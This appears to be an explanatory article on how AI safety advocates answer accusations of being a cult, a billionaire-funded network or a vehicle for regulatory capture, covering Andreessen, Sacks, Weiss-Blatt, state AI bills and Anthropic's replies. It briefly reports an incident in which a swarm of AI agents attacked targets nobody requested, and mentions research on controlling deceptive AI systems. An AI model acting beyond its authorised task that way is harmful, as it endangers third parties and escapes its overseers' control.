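# How AI safety advocates answer "doomer cult" and regulatory-capture accusations

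## The accusations and who makes them

AI safety advocacy is the effort to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The gravest risk, called existential risk or x-risk, is that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. Advocates include nonprofits, academics, philanthropic funders, former employees of AI companies, and some of the companies themselves, most visibly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their shared position is roughly that of a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

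Opponents call AI safety advocates "doomers", a mostly disparaging name for anyone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a disaster. Some opponents dispute the danger. Many also accuse the people who warn of it of being a cult, of running a campaign paid for entirely by a few billionaires, or of helping leading AI companies use regulation to eliminate their rivals. Critics often treat these accusations as one, although each is a different claim.

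### What would have to be true

The cult accusation concerns how people come to hold a belief. It is usually aimed at two groups. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money for AI safety. The rationalist community is centered on the internet forum LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk were first developed. Shared friendships, jargon and parties are weak evidence for the accusation, since most professions have them too. The accusation is true only if members hold their belief out of loyalty to the group. In that case, they would keep believing even if the evidence turned against them, and most outsiders who looked at the same evidence would not reach the same view.

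Critics who call the advocates a paid network are making one claim about who funds them and another about what the money causes. Anyone can check the funding against grant records. The effect of the money is harder to establish, because a few rich people could pay for nearly every organisation in the field and the public might still worry for its own reasons. The accusation holds only if public concern would be much weaker without the money. It also matters whether grants change what people say or go to people who were already saying it.

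Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In AI, the accusation is that safety rules shield incumbents from competition. To prove it, a critic has to show that a particular rule burdens newcomers more than the leading companies, and that those companies' influence, more than the public's need, explains the rule's form. The accusation can be true even if nobody is lying and the danger the rule addresses is real.

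### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's short article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the standard account of how moral campaigners and profiteers end up on the same side. Yandle, an economist, was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had joined a federal price-stability council to review proposed regulations, intending to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules he wanted to remove, and that some were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that businesses want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens see only a public purpose.

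Yandle's example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because it is easy to administer. He thought such arrangements worked best when the "solution" to a widely shared concern, such as alcohol, also moved money from one group to another, as this law does from bartenders to bootleggers.

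The model applies whether or not drink does harm, and the Baptist and the bootlegger don't have to conspire or even meet. It fits AI less neatly than its popularity suggests, because an AI company that campaigns for safety rules must then obey them, while a bootlegger already sells outside the law and loses nothing from Sunday closing. Yandle's example of the thirteenth-century London weavers is closer. They obtained a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth in the realm must have the dimensions of London cloth, a rule that bound them too but that they already met. Anyone who accuses a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) of capture is making a similar claim, and has to show that compliance is cheaper for the leader than for its rivals. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

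### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, applied the model to AI in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) replaced Sunday closing with the national Prohibition of the 1920s and sorted people calling for AI rules into the two camps. His Baptists sincerely fear existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more as members of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and from open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, as a precedent. He argued that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

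Andreessen's essay is strongest where it concedes that campaigners may be right. He wrote that they serve as cover for profiteers "even when the Baptists are right". This argument would hold even if AI were proven dangerous, so it cannot count as evidence that AI is safe.

He then stretched the model to cover anyone with a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", who he wrote is "probably a Bootlegger". But Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law, while a salaried researcher profits, at most, from the campaign and would keep the salary if no law ever passed. He is alleging a paid network but calling it capture, and he switches between the two accusations without acknowledging it.

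Further down, the essay on a16z's site says that "AI risk" "has developed into a cult", one with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Andreessen supported this by taking Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society, and inserting AI into it in square brackets. This proves less than he suggested, because a warning of catastrophe fits the definition whether it is true or false. His better argument was that people who fear AI mainly fail to say what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. If they could name no observation that would change their minds, that would support the cult accusation. He also granted that impugning motives is not enough, and answered the fear of extinction on its merits, arguing that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and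 that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

### The critics who followed

In 2024 a16z took the argument into a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harms. The firm campaigned on behalf of startups and open source. Its best point was that developers cannot control what others do with a published model, so liability for later misuse would discourage them from publishing at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bootlegger story is hard to reconcile with this fight, because OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it only guarded approval after amendments. The firm also had a financial interest of its own, since it invests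 in the startups it was defending.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology discourse and writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has made the fullest case that AI safety advocates form a paid network. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk from AI and, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a small circle of donors. She names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed exchange FTX. By far the largest giver was the grantmaker that Moskovitz funds, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Her strongest argument is that hundreds of separate organisations look like a broad movement even though a few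 donors supply much of their money.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, made both accusations while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025, he replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic disputed this. In November, Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research and called the donors and their grantees the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reported that, as evidence that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China saw more benefit than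 harm in the technology, against 39 per cent in the United States. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of grants, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic history.

Sacks is more persuasive when he discusses a particular rule. In October 2026 he attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) as a frontier system. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that in time it would "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies cross a fixed threshold each year and take on duties designed for giants. Readers can check this argument against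 the text of the bill without deciding what anyone at Anthropic believes.

Critics on the left, by contrast, want AI companies under tighter control and regard talk of extinction as a way of escaping it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected to the timing and effect of the executives' warnings, but declined to guess whether they were sincere. She argued that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and that they drew attention away from damage people could already see, including the use of AI in war. Her argument holds only if attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other, an empirical question that her article does not settle. It is also hard to reconcile with the view from the right that the same warnings bring too much regulation.

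### September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, this was mostly a quarrel among people who followed AI policy. An early sign of the change came in July, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

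Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and he told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action.

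*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that, almost as quickly, the researcher Parker Thayer came to see Coxon's thread as the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer's evidence was that accounts belonging to known doomers had spread the post in its first minutes, that these people and the AI companies belonged to overlapping funding networks, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn were investors in Anthropic. He also found the timing suspicious because Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI developer, agreed that people had been laying the groundwork for a "psy op" for a long time.

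The investments are a conflict of interest and deserve an answer. The early sharing is weaker evidence, because people who already fear AI would be the first to share such a post even without instructions. The motives also conflict, since an investor in Anthropic might gain from rules that hold back its rivals but would lose a lot of money if regulation destroyed the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, without halting training. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Andreessen had asked how anyone would recognise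 a danger zone, and Amodei offered this incident as an example of one.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic had already been accused of "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The second step was bound to bring more accusations, because leading companies that agree, with government approval, on how fast to improve their products look a good deal like the cartel in Andreessen's essay. Amodei also wrote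 that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably, Musk only days after his remark about a psy op, but others did not. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) introduced Amodei as "the effective altruist" and told him to shut up. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), President Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" he did not identify, though he accepted a need for some regulation. Sacks, the former AI czar and still an adviser to the president, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic".

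He also had a sharper reply. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he said the companies should slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them rather than a system of approvals. This turns the capture accusation into a test, since a company that fears its own product can hold it back without a law that binds its competitors. The test is hard for companies in a race, because one that slows down alone may fall behind. The official mood had shifted somewhat by November, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

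Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, was prepared to treat Amodei's concern as genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei was proposing to set the pace while winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective only because government penalties back them. Proof of Amodei's good faith would not answer Karpf's objection, just as Coxon's lost equity shows that he was not in it for the money but leaves open who gained from his warning. Sincerity does not answer the cult accusation either, because cult members are usually sincere. To answer it, advocates need reasons that an outsider can check. They need evidence about what moves public opinion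 to answer the accusation of a paid network, and a close reading of the rules and of who bears their cost to answer the accusation of capture.

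## Answers to the charge of regulatory capture

The fullest recent reply to the capture accusation is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published in October by Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger from the rationalist community. He addressed three explanations of why AI companies warn about their own products. Some critics think the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, and others think they distract from plagiarism and water use. The most popular explanation is regulatory capture. Alexander called all three "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be foolish.

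### Experts outside the companies

Alexander began with *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. He wrote that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of all respondents put the risk that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

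That wording includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. For the wording Alexander quoted, the 2023 median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates raised the mean.

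Nirit Weiss-Blatt is among the critics of earlier surveys in the series. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the main complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, including that few people had answered the extinction question and that the organisers wanted to please their funders. She explained that respondents are randomly given different versions of a question, so only about a quarter saw the version with a hundred-year limit, but at least 95 per cent answered some version. She also wrote that money for such work is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. Her answer about funders is weaker, since organisers who already share their funders' outlook would need no pressure from them.

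The response rate is a bigger problem. In 2023, when the method was much the same, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. Grace considers that normal for such a large mailing. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it should not have especially attracted worried researchers. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and their median was the same 5 per cent. Researchers already worried about AI therefore did not produce the result, but nobody knows what the 85 per cent who did not reply would have answered.

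Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and regretted it. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports his criticism that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough. She defends collecting them because people used to say nobody working in AI was worried, and the answers show otherwise. This finding is nearly all Alexander needs for his argument, which is about who is worried rather than how likely disaster is.

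However, his claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders compares two groups, so a pooled figure cannot support it. When Grace split the 2023 answers by group, the medians for industry and academia were both at least 5 per cent. This doesn't prove that the two groups are equally worried, but it does count against the idea that the fear comes from people on company payrolls.

Alexander also named individuals. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public about AI in 2023. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is unworried. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at "50/50". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him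 $2 million in equity. Alexander wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton had to quit Google to speak freely, so he belongs with those who left AI companies.

People who resign over safety show that the fear can persist after the financial motive is gone. But they are worried by definition, so we can't infer from them what the average former employee thinks. Working at an AI company doesn't reliably produce alarm either. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague in September 2026.

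None of this testimony endorses any company's bill. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may want a treaty, a ban, stricter liability or more research. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Stopping would go well beyond Amodei's plan and cost Anthropic a great deal. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. His view is compatible with everything the outside experts say about the danger.

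### Fears older than the companies

Alexander's main example of a leader who worried early is Dario Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. The record of the debate is 62 pages long.

By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, mainly on safety. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise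 money and win.

These episodes make it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. The 2017 episode is stronger evidence than the 2013 one because it concerns policy. His 2026 proposal that companies and then governments agree on a pace looks a lot like his adviser's 2017 plan, made when Amodei had no company of his own to protect.

His interests have changed since then, even if his beliefs have not. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Someone in Amodei's position could sincerely want regulation and still, without any scheming, find that the most reasonable version is the one his company can accept. His early concern is good evidence that he is sincere, but poor evidence about the merits of a particular clause in a bill. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself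 in* (Karpf, 2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, Karpf accepted that the insiders mean what they say but denied that this gives anyone else a reason to believe them. He added that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community, so the debate with Yudkowsky that helps Amodei against the capture accusation is also useful to people who make the cult accusation.

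### Would the plot pay?

Alexander wrote that the corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb", and a complaint from one of Anthropic's critics supports his argument. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei was fuelling public hostility to AI. Baker worried that this hostility, already a factor in opposition to data centres, was making business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, Amodei's warnings are a very poor way to promote AI.

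However, Kahn reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. The warnings evidently did not scare customers away, though the growth more likely came from demand for coding tools than from fear of extinction.

The argument works better against the hype theory than against capture. A policy that hurts the AI industry as a whole can still help its leading company, and a company could attempt capture even if the plan were foolish. More importantly, capture doesn't require a conspiracy. In the Baptists-and-bootleggers model, a rule may come to favour the leading companies simply because they had the expertise and wrote the first draft. Alexander refutes the cruder version of the accusation, which is the one his title describes.

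### Anthropic's own replies

Sacks first accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, soon after California passed SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks had attacked, called the accusation "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him as saying that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had failed to act, and that it would prefer a single federal standard. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit the whole industry, and compared them to the labels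 on food and medicine. Amodei followed with a company statement that month, writing that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

He returned to the subject in August 2026 in a long post on X replying to Baker. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation ends in capture, while people outside that group see it as a check on corporate power. He considered both views too simple. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

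Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers carried on. He also wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

All of this shows what Anthropic says it wants but not why, since a company trying to shut out competitors would also say it cared about startups. SB 53 is more informative, because if the law favored big AI companies, it is odd that only one of them asked for it. This isn't decisive, because a transparency rule costs least to a company that already publishes the required documents. Yandle's London weavers were in the same position. The exemptions are easier to judge, because anyone can look them up and work out whom they help.

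### Who pays under a revenue threshold

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the kind of exemption Amodei described. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million.

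Suppose compliance costs every developer above the $500 million revenue threshold a hypothetical $10 million a year. A firm just above the threshold would spend about 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. The gap matters more when measured against profit. If both firms would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the smaller would lose about 20 per cent of its profit and the larger 0.2 per cent. A startup with revenue of $50 million would pay nothing because it falls below the threshold.

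The reply that the rules bind only large developers is true, and it answers the claim that such a law crushes startups, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture. The cost of complying is still easiest for the very largest firms to bear and hardest for a company that has just grown past the threshold, which is the sort of company most likely to challenge them. Kahn, who agrees with Amodei that regulation is needed, concedes that big restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small ones do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is somewhat weak, because opening a restaurant costs far less than building a frontier model.

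Compliance costs also matter less because frontier AI is so expensive. A $10 million compliance bill is 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases Alexander as estimating elsewhere that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to training costs. If that is about right, who can compete will depend on the cost of computing rather than paperwork. The estimate would not hold under the approval system Sacks fears, where the main burden is months of delay, but developers can publish a framework and report incidents without waiting for approval. A legislature could also shrink the gap at the revenue threshold by making duties grow with revenue above it instead of imposing them all at once.

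### What researchers have found about capture

Academic work on AI companies' political influence only partly supports Sacks. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Industry influence that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and most did not think that American AI policy had been captured.

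Two of the three who discussed competition played it down. One said regulatory barriers made little sense given billion-dollar training runs, which still seems right. The other said AI companies were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

Other parts of the interviews give critics stronger support. A former congressional staffer explained that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, because this saves it further spending and forces competitors up to the same level. Experts also worried about agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems and remedies policymakers consider. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and one example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. Laws that require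 developers to publish safety frameworks follow a pattern the companies set. This influence might be harmless, or even useful if the pattern is a good one, but it is the kind that the definition of capture requires.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles, from lobbying to disregard for existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter rules. These arguments against regulation are much closer to what Sacks and a16z say than to what Anthropic says.

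There are reasons to treat the counts with caution. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection on the subject that the researchers' circle had put together, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around three AI summits, the last in early 2025. Two annotators, working separately, chose identical labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their study also does not clear Anthropic, since their definition of "Big AI" includes the company and their list of mechanisms includes hype and "ethics washing".

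Some advocates respond by questioning their accusers' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the story of a bought campaign because they want AI left unregulated, although he grants that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. Wei and colleagues also doubted that some companies' warnings about capture were sincere, and cited Andreessen and his firm. The suspicion is fair, but an accusation can be true even if a venture capitalist profits from it. Judging it false because of its source is the genetic fallacy, and safety advocates complain when others commit it against them.

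Not all the warnings come from investors in rival companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, describes how technology companies that call for regulation help to write it and so "convert public fears into private moats". Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian argument that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more consolidated. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has warned of an oligopoly. These critics worry about the structure of the market, so rules that leave room for smaller developers and freely downloadable models would answer them, but pointing to a company's good intentions does not.

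### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Chatbot subscribers took the oligopoly worry to court within a week of Amodei's call to pace the frontier. On 18 September 2026, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

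The subscribers' complaint is only an allegation, and executives who publicly share a view have not necessarily agreed to act together. People running a secret cartel would also be unlikely to ask the government's permission. Still, the subscribers are right that if the leading companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money and the companies can spend less on competing, even if the slowdown prevents a disaster.

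Advocates answer that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July gave competitive pressure as their reason for asking the government to help build tools for pacing AI. One signatory, John Schulman, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a smaller developer than the ones in the lawsuit. He added that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Antitrust law makes that risky, because without a public authority in charge, an agreement on safety can look the same from outside as an agreement on output.

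Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would suit a narrow agreement, for example on outside testing, better than one on the speed of AI progress.

### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. Sacks objected to its computing threshold, but people who fear AI attacked the bill too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long argued that AI could be catastrophic, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

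Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of the safety cause, objected that the draft seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. He also read it as setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. His objection to the draft was one of nine complaints he listed about Anthropic. Another was that the newest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

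This is the critics' best evidence, because the company wrote the text and would benefit from it. A single federal law has an innocent justification, which Clark had given a year earlier, and small companies gain the most from not having to follow fifty sets of rules. But if the federal rule is weaker than the state laws it replaces, the largest developers escape the states' supervision. If its threshold is also too low, mid-sized companies take on new duties. Sacks and Mowshowitz could therefore both be right about the same draft. A bill that has not passed is at most an attempt at capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, but Sacks is alleging an attempt.

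Amodei answered Calvin at length. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, took responsibility for that, and defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He responded to Calvin's list with his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill: its support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger, its strict safeguards against biological weapons, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had incurred these losses.

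Amodei also restated the strategy behind them, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by building AI responsibly, and that it can do this far more effectively from the frontier. On that theory, whatever keeps Anthropic in front also serves safety, so even if Amodei is sincere, he would have trouble telling a rule that protects the public from one that protects his company's lead. Mowshowitz and Calvin found fault with the draft without needing to settle his motives, by asking what it would stop the states from doing.

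## Answers to the charge of a billionaire-funded network

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. In December 2023 she estimated their spending on existential risk from AI at about half a billion dollars, and by November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion. Advocates dispute what follows from this, replying that the largest funder publishes its grants, that a claim can be true whoever pays for it, and that donors did not create the public's unease about AI. These replies answer most of what David Sacks said, but they are weaker against the complaint, which spread in September 2026, that some of the money for scrutinising AI companies now comes from owning shares in them.

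### What the donors pay for

Weiss-Blatt's total is much larger than any publicity budget and includes grants for laboratory experiments as well as campaigns. Roytburg describes the total as money for efforts to study or mitigate the risk, and the recipients on Weiss-Blatt's map include university labs, campaign groups and blogs.

Coefficient Giving's own figures make it believable that all the donors together gave $1 billion over a decade. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including malaria, farm animals and housing. About 15 per cent of that, $157 million, went to technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. The $157 million excludes grants for AI policy. Coefficient Giving alone therefore spent $203 million on technical research in two years.

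Berger also concedes much of Weiss-Blatt's history. He wrote that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" from 2015. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field, some on the safety staff of the biggest AI companies. Berger added that for many of its best grants, Coefficient first had to recruit a founder or more or less set up the organisation itself. This is close to what Weiss-Blatt means when she calls the movement "top down".

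Advocates object to the idea that all these groups act together. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks made out. The best evidence for his view came a year later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had earlier received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, signed a public statement against the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. A network run for Anthropic's benefit would be unlikely to do that the day before the largest share sale in history. But groups that disagree bitterly about Anthropic can still share the belief that AI may destroy humanity, which is the belief their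 funders looked for.

### Published grants

Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so outsiders can look up who receives its money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites grant records showing that Coefficient had awarded it $36,566,000. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and financial interests that could bias them, and the organization's lawyers can recommend taking someone off a grant. Berger mentioned in his letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

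Tax records bear on what Sacks called "propaganda money". On its *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation answered "no" when asked whether it had paid to "carry on propaganda, or otherwise attempt to influence legislation". This is a narrow legal question, because American foundations may give general support to charities that also lobby.

This openness makes a secret plot implausible, but nobody can tell from it which applicants Coefficient turned down or what the recipients would have written without the money.

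### When the source of money matters

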